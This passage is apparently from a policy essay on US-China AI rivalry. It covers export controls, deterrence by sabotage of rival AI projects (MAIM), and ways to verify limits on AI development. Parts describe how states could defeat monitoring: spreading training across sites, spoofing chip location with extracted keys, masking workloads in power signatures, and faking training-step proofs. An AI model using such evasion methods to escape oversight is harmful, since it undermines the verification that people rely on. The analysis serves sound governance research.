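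Domestic makers held 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, but that share is weaker evidence of their output than it seems. It would have grown even if they had made no more chips, because Nvidia was selling fewer.

### How many months the controls are worth

The Institute for Progress's figures imply that China's lag grows by about 3.25 months each time the American advantage in compute doubles. The table applies this rate to the AI Futures Project's tentative estimate that controls make Chinese compute 60 percent more expensive, and to the forecasts for rented capacity.

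| Assumption | American advantage grows by a factor of | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| Controls make Chinese compute 60 percent dearer, and Chinese budgets stay the same | 1.6 | 2.2 months |
| New rule removes half of rented compute, when renting supplies a quarter of China's total | 1.14 | 0.6 months |
| New rule removes all of it | 1.33 | 1.3 months |
| New rule removes all of it, when renting supplies a third of the total | 1.5 | 1.9 months |

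The last two rows fit the report in Tom's Hardware that the lag could grow from seven months to nine, although that forecast also accounted for better defences against distillation. The effect on a particular lab could be larger. A lab that rented half its computing power and lost that half would fall about three months further behind.

These are small gains, because capability rises slowly with compute. To lengthen the American lead from seven months to 12, controls alone would have to cut China's compute by about two-thirds, and to reach 24 months, by 97 percent. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei would use that time for safety work. By this arithmetic, the upper half of that range looks out of reach unless distillation matters far more than the evidence suggests.

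The record of China's lag can't show whether the controls slow the spread. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show how large the lag was before them. A steady lag could mean that the controls have no effect or that they offset rapid Chinese progress.

Adding two or three months to the lead may still be worthwhile. If the two countries are close, that is a large part of the total, and it gives defenders more time to prepare for the next open-weight model. The lag in months also doesn't measure how many AI agents a company can run or how many people it can serve, both of which depend on compute. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away subscribers in July because it was short of compute.

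### Self-reliance, copying and bad relations

Critics say the controls speed up the industry they are meant to hold back. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as a bet that American innovation would outrun China's efforts to replace American technology. The controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than the 14 to 16 nanometre generation, but CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. CSIS adds that officials underestimated how far labs could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

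Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls aren't the only reason it has one. But they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips they would otherwise have rejected, and those sales pay for the development of better ones. Controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand, so the argument that controls promote self-reliance is stronger against a ban on chips alone than against a ban on both. US senators have proposed making the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.

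DeepSeek's V5 will be a useful test of the controls. If DeepSeek trains a frontier model on Huawei chips at a reasonable cost, they will have become much less effective. If the model is late or weak, the case for them will look considerably stronger.

The controls also make distillation more attractive to labs that are short of chips. But distillation saves money even when chips are plentiful, so Chinese labs would probably have copied American models anyway.

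The harm to relations with other governments is easier to see. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to the common understanding between the two sides. The administration published the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the dispute has already weakened enforcement. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, but a different department has to enforce it.

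Friendly countries have complaints too. Commerce has warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). At the G7 summit in June, President Macron told Trump that if America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, this would harm both its customers and its own AI companies. Customers worried about this can download a Chinese model, so controls meant to slow the spread of American technology may increase the use of Chinese models.

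### What chip controls can't do after publication

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3 fits on ten H200s, which have a combined TPP of 158,320, or 1.3 percent of the new threshold. A Chinese company could rent enough chips to load 75 copies of Kimi K3 without anyone needing a licence under the data-centre rule, and each copy can serve many users at once. A criminal group based in a country without an American arms embargo is outside that rule, however many chips it rents.

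Retraining a published model to remove its refusals also takes little computing, and any threshold low enough to catch it would affect ordinary businesses too.

Controls can still hinder someone who wants to run 100,000 copies of a model, or to train a much better one from it, because either requires a great many chips, which may be hard to get. A small group that needs only one capable copy can use chips already in service, so controls don't hinder it in this way.

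## Could the threat of sabotage deter a state from building superintelligence?

Chip controls can slow a rival, but they can't stop a state that is determined to build superintelligence. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. This threat might discourage an open bid, but it is much weaker than the nuclear threat that inspired it, because a state would have to act against a nuclear-armed rival before it had proof.

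### From spying to missiles

The argument starts from the belief that a state with sole control of superintelligence could probably dominate all others. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that the proposal's authors also believe that the major powers understand this danger and watch each other's projects, and that a state will sabotage a rival that gets close. The risk of an accident is another reason for sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the proposal's authors as arguing that a rival's AI threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. In Tan's "suicide region", a state can only deploy a dangerous AI itself or let its rival do so, and sabotage would add a third choice.

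A state would begin by spying to learn how far its rival had got. It might then secretly degrade a training run, for instance by corrupting the data so that weeks of computing produced a useless model. The next step would be open cyberattacks, and the last would be physical attacks on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attack as a last resort. Each step probably does more damage and carries a greater risk of war than the one before.

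The authors also propose ways to make the standoff safer. As AI Frontiers describes them, the two states would communicate, verify each other's claims and prepare effective methods of sabotage. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

MAIM is one part of a wider plan that also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which means not falling behind other states. Mazarr considers MAIM the linchpin. MAIM can conflict with competitiveness, because a state that works hard to stay ahead may look to its rival as if it is seeking dominance.

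Hendrycks and his co-authors expect deterrence to emerge from the race by itself, because "states will act to disable threatening AI projects", and they recommend policies to keep it stable. Their prediction is hard to test, because the threat should matter only when a state comes close to dominance. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 don't support it, since the companies attributed them to their own incidents and their concerns about security and alignment. But a defender of MAIM could reply that no project was yet alarming enough to provoke sabotage.

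### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does each side threaten? | To destroy the attacker's country | To break or delay an AI project |
| When does it act? | After the other side attacks | Before the other side succeeds |
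| How visible is the trigger? | A nuclear attack is hard to miss | Much of the progress happens inside laboratories and data centres |
| Can a state that waits still respond? | Yes, if enough of its weapons survive | Perhaps not, if the rival's AI can block the sabotage |

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, so neither gained by going first and both could wait for proof. Under MAIM, a state that waits for proof may wait too long. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier pointed out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone stops it could then prevent the other side's attack.

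China and the United States would both still have nuclear weapons after losing a data centre, so MAD would continue to apply under MAIM. A government considering bombing an American or Chinese data centre would have to weigh how a nuclear-armed country might respond.

Much therefore depends on whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. If he is right, a state that loses the race can still protect itself and has much less reason to risk a war over its rival's AI.

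### When would a state strike?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. A state gains from sabotage if

c × L × p > D + w × W

Here c is the chance that the rival will gain dominance if left alone, L is the loss this would cause, and p is the chance that sabotage prevents it. D is the direct cost of the operation, w is the chance that it starts a war, and W is the loss that war would cause. The numbers below are invented. In each row, c is 0.3, L and W are both 100, and D is 2.

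| Operation | Chance it prevents dominance | Chance of war | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that often works | 0.5 | 0.10 | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| The same, but it usually only delays | 0.2 | 0.10 | 6 | 12 | No |
| Secret cyberattack that usually only delays | 0.2 | 0.01 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Missile attack on data centres | 0.8 | 0.50 | 24 | 52 | No |

The first decision is very sensitive to the numbers. If the chance of war rises from 10 to 13 percent, the state no longer gains by striking. If a war would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the expected cost rises to 102, and the state would have to be almost certain of avoiding war to gain by striking. But if the state also puts the loss from being dominated at 1,000, the benefit rises to 150, and it strikes. A government that believed "Better dead than Red" would therefore be much more willing to use sabotage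 than one that thought it could live with defeat.

Deterrence also requires the threat to change the rival's decision. Suppose the rival's project costs it 8, and dominance is worth 100 to it. Without interference, it can expect 0.3 × 100 − 8 = 22. The sabotage in the table's first row would halve its chance of dominance to 15 percent and add a 10 percent risk of war, leaving it with 15 − 8 − 10 = −3. The rival therefore does better to hold back only if it is at least 88 percent sure that the sabotage will come. At 50 percent, it can still expect 9.5 from going ahead, so a state that is fully prepared to strike may fail to deter a rival that doubts it will.

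Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, without giving numbers, that MAIM can work only if the main states already believe in it. In particular, each must believe that the other considers advanced AI extremely dangerous or a route to dominance.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China, which is closer to how it would unfold than a single decision to strike or not. A state could start with a quiet cyberattack, watch the reaction and then decide whether to go further.

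### Could a rival see it coming?

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far along it is. AI Frontiers doubts that either country would know. Spies and satellites can follow chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, even though American intelligence agencies had presumably been watching Chinese AI for years. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and a breakthrough at any of them could come quickly.

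False alarms are as dangerous as missed bids for dominance. Suppose that 5 percent of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an intelligence service flags 90 percent of these but also 10 percent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so 32 percent of its alarms would be correct. In the table's first row, sabotage is worthwhile once the chance of dominance exceeds 24 percent. If every real bid would succeed unless sabotaged, a rational state would therefore act on every alarm, and about two-thirds of the projects it attacked would be harmless.

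The best reply is that the two countries don't need to be equally good at watching each other. American companies are ahead, so for now China would have the greater need to spot a bid for dominance, and it has the easier job. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that American security probably isn't good enough to stop China from following technical progress inside American projects. This fits RAND's finding that no developer could yet keep out the most capable states. Americans would have more trouble infiltrating a Chinese laboratory, though they can at least download many Chinese models.

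But spies who can follow a project that closely may also be able to copy it. If China could steal an American superintelligence, the United States would no longer have sole control, and China would have less reason to sabotage the project. The United States also can't easily tell an intruder who is checking on a training run from one who has come to steal the weights, so the spying that MAIM depends on could itself cause a crisis. Each side would also have reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

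### What is a delay worth?

Even successful sabotage may only postpone superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that chips and algorithms would keep improving while the largest projects were delayed, until a developer no longer needed an enormous data centre. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 4,400 in three years. A project of that size would be a much smaller target, and many more organisations could afford it.

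A state relying on sabotage would also have to keep succeeding. If each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of five successes in a row would be about 3 percent, and the target would probably learn from every attempt.

A delay can still be useful. China trails by about seven months, so an attack that set the leading American project back by that long would roughly close the gap, unless another American company was close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence could provide time for safety research and for agreements between governments. They say this matters most if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is near. The value of the delay then depends on how the two countries use it, because a state that only wants to catch up will spend the time building its own AI.

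### What if the sites are hardened or scattered?

A developer that expects sabotage will protect itself, and AI may help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine projects with so many AI systems finding and fixing security flaws that even a state's best hackers make little progress. They also note that severe, precisely targeted cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states that are good at hacking. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, a rival state's only remaining way to sabotage the project would be a missile strike.

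In the table, the missile attack isn't worthwhile when the rival has a 30 percent chance of dominance. With the other numbers unchanged, it becomes worthwhile at 65 percent. Hardening would therefore remove the milder early options and leave a state with no worthwhile response until the danger looked severe. The state would then have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war.

Mazarr argues that even the threat of military attack isn't credible, because neither country can hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection if the target is a whole national industry, but a weaker one if a single project needs a few very large data centres, because an attacker may have to hit only those. The threat's credibility would then depend on how widely the project's computing is dispersed, and the threat itself gives both countries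 a reason to disperse it.

Building data centres away from cities, as proposed, would reduce deaths from an attack, but it wouldn't make the sites easier to sabotage quietly. The plan's nonproliferation goal could make quiet sabotage harder, because keeping foreign governments' hackers away from the weights also helps protect a project from sabotage by hackers. An attacker can still cut a data centre's power without getting near the weights, so protecting them doesn't completely conflict with keeping the site vulnerable. Still, a government would have to accept leaving its most valuable project vulnerable to its main rival, and it's hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing agreeing to that.

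### Where is the line?

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it, but Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a state should attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, from "a thousand incremental steps", so AI might be far better than people at mathematics while still struggling to turn scientific ideas into tested products. Each step would look too small to justify a war, even if together they changed the balance of power.

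One possible trigger for sabotage is the point at which AI takes over its own development, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call "intelligence recursion", because a small lead could then grow quickly. But AI already does part of this work, and its share is rising gradually, so someone would have to decide how much is too much and then measure it inside a rival's laboratory. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor, which suggests that such a rule can at least be written. An American inspector could enforce it at an American company, but a Chinese intelligence officer would find it much harder to judge from outside whether the company had broken it.

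A vague red line may still deter, since a state that doesn't know exactly what will provoke its rival may stay well away from anything that could. But the state may also assume that its next small step is safe because the last one was.

Gradual progress would also weaken the case for MAIM. If no single step gives anyone complete dominance, a state loses little by letting a rival take the next step, so it has little reason to attack. Mazarr therefore thinks that MAIM prepares for a world that probably won't exist. His conclusion depends on his forecast of gradual progress. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the line would be clearer, but states would have much less time to react.

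### Could a mistake start a war?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND response published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread it. AI Frontiers describes a possible escalation in which a state that thinks its rival is about to sabotage it may attack first, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a government that wrongly believes, perhaps because its rival has started to hide its work, that a data centre is training the most advanced AI yet, and fires missiles at it.

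Other researchers think a deliberate attack is unlikely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would push a state towards preventive war, a war to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Burdette and Demelash are among the most doubtful that such a war would happen, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are among the most worried. Rendall and colleagues cite the working paper, along with Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, to support their own doubts about such a war. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic disadvantage.

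According to the newsletter Import AI's summary of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the RAND paper, war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This makes it hard for experts to decide what to tell leaders. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence won't start a war over it, but they won't prepare for it either. If experts convince them that it is close and decisive, they may prepare by planning an attack.

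These two groups of critics can't both be fully right. If states would never attack, MAIM can't deter anyone, but it is also unlikely to start a war. If states are ready to attack on weak evidence, the threat is credible, but the danger of a mistake is high. A government would want its rival to be sure that it would respond to a real bid for dominance and to nothing else, but the poor quality of the evidence makes this very hard.

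Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The title claims that deterrence is better than the alternatives, which is easier to defend than a claim that it is safe. In his earlier forum post *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, Hendrycks rejected one alternative, voluntary pauses by companies, arguing that they can't change governments' desire for military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say whether deterrence would make it more or less likely.

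### What China seems to think

Since American companies lead, MAIM would restrain them only if China were willing to sabotage an American project. There is little sign that Chinese officials see AI in a way that would lead them to do so. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, not an approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. This fits Chan's view that Beijing isn't aiming at AGI. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

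These are outsiders' accounts, and the Chinese government has good reasons not to discuss plans for sabotage. If they are accurate, MAIM currently lacks its most important threat, that of Chinese sabotage against American projects. American companies can pursue superintelligence openly because the Chinese government, which should be alarmed, doesn't expect them to succeed. It could change its mind quickly if an American system began to improve itself rapidly, and it might then have only weeks to decide on a response it had never planned or announced. The United States wouldn't have been deterred by a threat it didn't know about, so the situation would carry the dangers of MAIM without the benefits.

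### Does the threat make racing pointless?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as one way to persuade states not to race. They begin with the usual argument for racing and then change two of its payoffs. The table shows one state's payoffs, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

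They lower the payoff when both states race because racing makes several separate disasters more likely. Making AI do what its designers intend would prevent only one of these, a takeover by the AI itself. It wouldn't stop a government from using such an AI to seize power, or a frightened rival from starting a war. Societies might also break down under a series of rapid changes, or gradually hand control to machines because of competition.

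A state that races alone to build superintelligence may not achieve dominance. It would probably need a large lead, and a rival that fell behind could steal the model or sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage therefore reduces the value of racing, even if no state has announced a policy of deterrence.

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this is no longer true after their changes. This is only just correct, because racing and holding back are now equally good if the rival holds back, at 3 each. If the rival races, racing is still better, at 1 against 0, so a state never does worse by racing. If a stronger threat of sabotage lowered the payoff for racing alone slightly, say to 2.5, the game would become a stag hunt, and both states could hold back if they trusted each other. The threat could have this effect even if sabotage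 did not stop every project.

The two philosophers still prefer cooperation. They expect deterrence to be temporary, and they say it could make AI itself more dangerous, because each state would want systems that could prevail against a powerful opponent. Training an AI for that purpose might encourage it to seek power. But states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and a slower race would leave more time to find and correct such tendencies. The philosophers can't say which effect would be stronger.

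### Resilience instead of threats

Some RAND researchers want to make a rival's AI less frightening rather than threaten to destroy it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind, and make society better able to withstand AI-assisted attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to protect its AI systems and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-assisted forces. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down.

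A government can't apply both Mazarr's approach and MAIM to the same data centre, because they treat hardening in opposite ways. Mazarr wants data centres to be hidden, dispersed and well defended, so that neither side expects to gain from attacking first. Under MAIM, the same precautions would rule out the milder forms of sabotage and leave war as the only option.

A country can start building resilience on its own, without trusting anyone, and much of the work would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Better protection for hospitals and power stations, for example, also helps against ordinary criminals. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and a promise not to attack would be easiest to break when a rival seemed close to victory.

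Resilience also doesn't stop a reckless project. If a state is about to lose control of a superintelligence, well-defended data centres in another country may not protect anyone, and a promise not to interfere would rule out sabotage, the one response that might help. Mazarr's strategy is better if AI develops as gradually as he expects. If AI develops faster, a state might wish it had kept some means of sabotage, even if it had never relied on the threat to keep the peace.

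## How could two rivals check that each keeps to limits on AI development?

A joint slowdown appeals to a government only if it can verify, without relying on its rival's word, whether the other side has slowed down too. With today's methods, the United States and China could probably find a very large data centre that wasn't carefully hidden, and they could confirm that a known one was switched off. They couldn't yet confirm what a working data centre was computing unless one side let the other see its secrets.

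### Three things to check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organise the problem around three tasks:

- **Finding the chips.** Each state has to know where its rival keeps every large stock of AI chips.
- **Ruling out forbidden work.** It has to know that nobody is using those chips for a banned training run.
- **Confirming what the rival reports.** If the rival says that it trained a model in a certain way, or that the model passed a safety test, inspectors need to know that the claim is true and concerns the right model.

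An agreement needs checks for false reports, misuse of known data centres and secret data centres, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the easiest way. Suppose inspectors would catch a false report 90 percent of the time and misuse of a known data centre 80 percent of the time, but would find a secret data centre only 20 percent of the time. A cheating state would build the secret data centre, so the chance of catching it would be 20 percent.

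Most proposals count chips, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms have no physical form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, therefore covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This exempts universities and small companies, but it also misses a small team that runs a dangerous model on a few servers.

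### Finding the chips

Each government would first give the other a register of its large data centres and chips, and update it as chips arrived, moved or wore out. Inspectors would visit the sites, count chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5 percent of the chips on a site's list were missing, checking 60 random serial numbers would expose at least one gap about 95 percent of the time, provided the staff couldn't guess which numbers the inspectors would pick.

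New chips are easier to follow than old ones because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. This would work better for American chips than for Chinese ones, because American inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories.

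Old chips are harder to track because many have changed hands. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings where 15 percent of the chips are housed, though it looked only for large sites.

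Inspectors don't always have to visit a data centre in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs staff around the site. It proposes trying such methods on exported chips first, to test them before a wider agreement depends on them.

Servers could also check a chip's location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of such techniques, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can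 put it in another machine, which will then reply from the expected place while the real chip runs somewhere else.

A state that suspects a secret site can search for it from above. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers. The building covers only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are very rare on American commercial buildings that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four below that size. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

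Electricity records give a similar clue, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and American officials have counted 137 of these mines, some using up to 500 MW. Inspectors also need the local power company's help, which a cheating government is unlikely to offer.

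Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. This seems right, since a state that disguises a building still needs chips to train a model.

### How large a project could stay hidden?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one side tries to complete such a run in secret in 90 days. If its H100s run at 40 percent of their top speed, as in the calculation for rented chips, the project needs

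10²⁶ ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,500 chips

The site would draw about 32 MW at Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip, or about 45 MW if cooling and other equipment added 40 percent. Both figures are well above the 10 MW at which analysts can usually recognise a data centre from space. The table shows the same calculation for other limits.

| Limit on training (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Could a rival find the site? |
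|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 325 MW | Very likely |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 32 MW | Probably, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The strictest limits are the hardest to enforce by looking for data centers, and would depend almost entirely on good records of who has which chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose a systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report how much compute they used.

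The last column assumes that nobody is trying very hard to hide a site. A determined state could build underground or inside an ordinary factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. A million untraced chips would be enough for about 30 sites of 32,500, if each chip were as good as an H100. The 10 MW figure rests on a single study. All these judgements come from public research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

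Better algorithms make the problem worse. If they keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the requirement will fall by a factor of ten in about 27 months. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵ in early 2029, and the secret project would move from the second row of the table to the third. The governments could lower the limit to match, but each reduction would bring more companies and buildings under inspection. Better chips also shrink the site needed, though they don't reduce the compute used.

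A state can also spread a training run over several sites. Ten sites with 3,250 chips each would draw about 3 MW apiece. The chips must keep exchanging results, which normally requires extremely fast connections, but newer methods exchange them less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one project synchronised its machines only every 38 minutes. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and nobody knows whether the methods will work as well at that scale.

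A limit on training also does not cover improvements made afterwards. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best one, and both methods use compute only when someone uses the model. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically needs less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is at most 325 chips running for 90 days. A developer could also secretly train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller model that stays under the limit.

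### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to account for how its chips' time was used. They add up the hours the chips could have run, then subtract the hours spent on work they have checked and the hours they know the chips were off. The remainder is the most chip time the owner could have used for something else.

Even if inspectors account for nearly all of the computing at a site, the unexplained remainder can be large. If they can't explain 5 percent of the chip time at a site with 100,000 H100s, the owner could have secretly used the equivalent of 5,000 chips. In 90 days, these could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would break a limit of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁶. Across a million chips, the same 5 percent would break a limit of 10²⁶ if the owner could combine the unexplained time at many sites.

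One way to account for how chips are used is to put sensors on their power supply. Training keeps chips busy in a different pattern from answering customers' questions, and Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to fool anyone, and a state could run pointless calculations to make one kind of work look like another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a paper from November 2026, addresses this problem with recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including bursts of training hidden within what the operator had declared to be ordinary service.

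Network taps copy a random sample of the data that chips or servers send each other, and inspectors' computers check whether it matches the declared work. Taps between servers can go into existing data centres, but tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that they often build into the same package as the chip.

A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry text answers to customers but not the results that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. The new training methods that work over slower connections weaken this method too.

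The most direct way to check is through the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of each program the chip runs. Some of the parts already exist, but they have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break the protection on an Intel security module. A state that owns the chips can also open them up and work on them in a laboratory. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost around $120 billion.

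When nothing else gives enough confidence, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they judge that monitoring known chips is feasible. A total halt is therefore much easier to verify than a rule that permits some work and forbids the rest, but it also means giving up everything else those chips could do.

### Confirming that a training run or test was genuine

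A developer can prove its account of a training run by letting inspectors repeat parts of the run. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights. It gives inspectors these copies along with the training data and code. The inspectors choose two consecutive copies at random, repeat the declared steps from the earlier one, and check whether the result closely matches the later one.

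If a run has 1,000 such intervals and the developer has faked 5 percent of them, inspectors who repeat 60 will catch at least one fake about 95 percent of the time. Repeating 60 intervals takes 6 percent of the original computation. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that would require about 1,950 H100s for 90 days, so the inspectors would need a sizeable data centre of their own.

Researchers have found ways to cheat this check. A developer may be able to construct data that makes an invented step look real, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved a practical version of the method secure. Repeating the work also shows only that the declared run took place, so inspectors still have to account for the remaining chip time to learn whether there was another run.

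A developer could submit a harmless model for a safety test and then use a different one. Inspectors can guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the model in use. Confidential computing, which can also protect weights from theft, could keep the test questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the inspectors. Britain's AISI has tried an early version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. None of this helps if the test is bad, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is still too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

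### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The thorough methods all require access to what a state most wants to protect. Inspectors can't repeat a training run without the weights, data and code, and a government that had spent heavily to keep Chinese spies out of American laboratories would not let Chinese inspectors copy them.

Baker and colleagues propose a building where one state can check the other's AI models without being able to copy them. The inspecting state supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their results. The inspected state guards the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The weights and data go in, and only a short answer comes out, such as "complies" or "does not comply", which is far too small to contain a terabyte of weights.

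The computers' answer could still be too short to settle a dispute. If they report a violation, the accused government will want to know why, and each further detail reveals a little more about its model. Human inspectors are better than a fixed program at following up something odd, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually be able to follow up oddities and then have their memory erased by their operators, though both governments would have to trust the AI.

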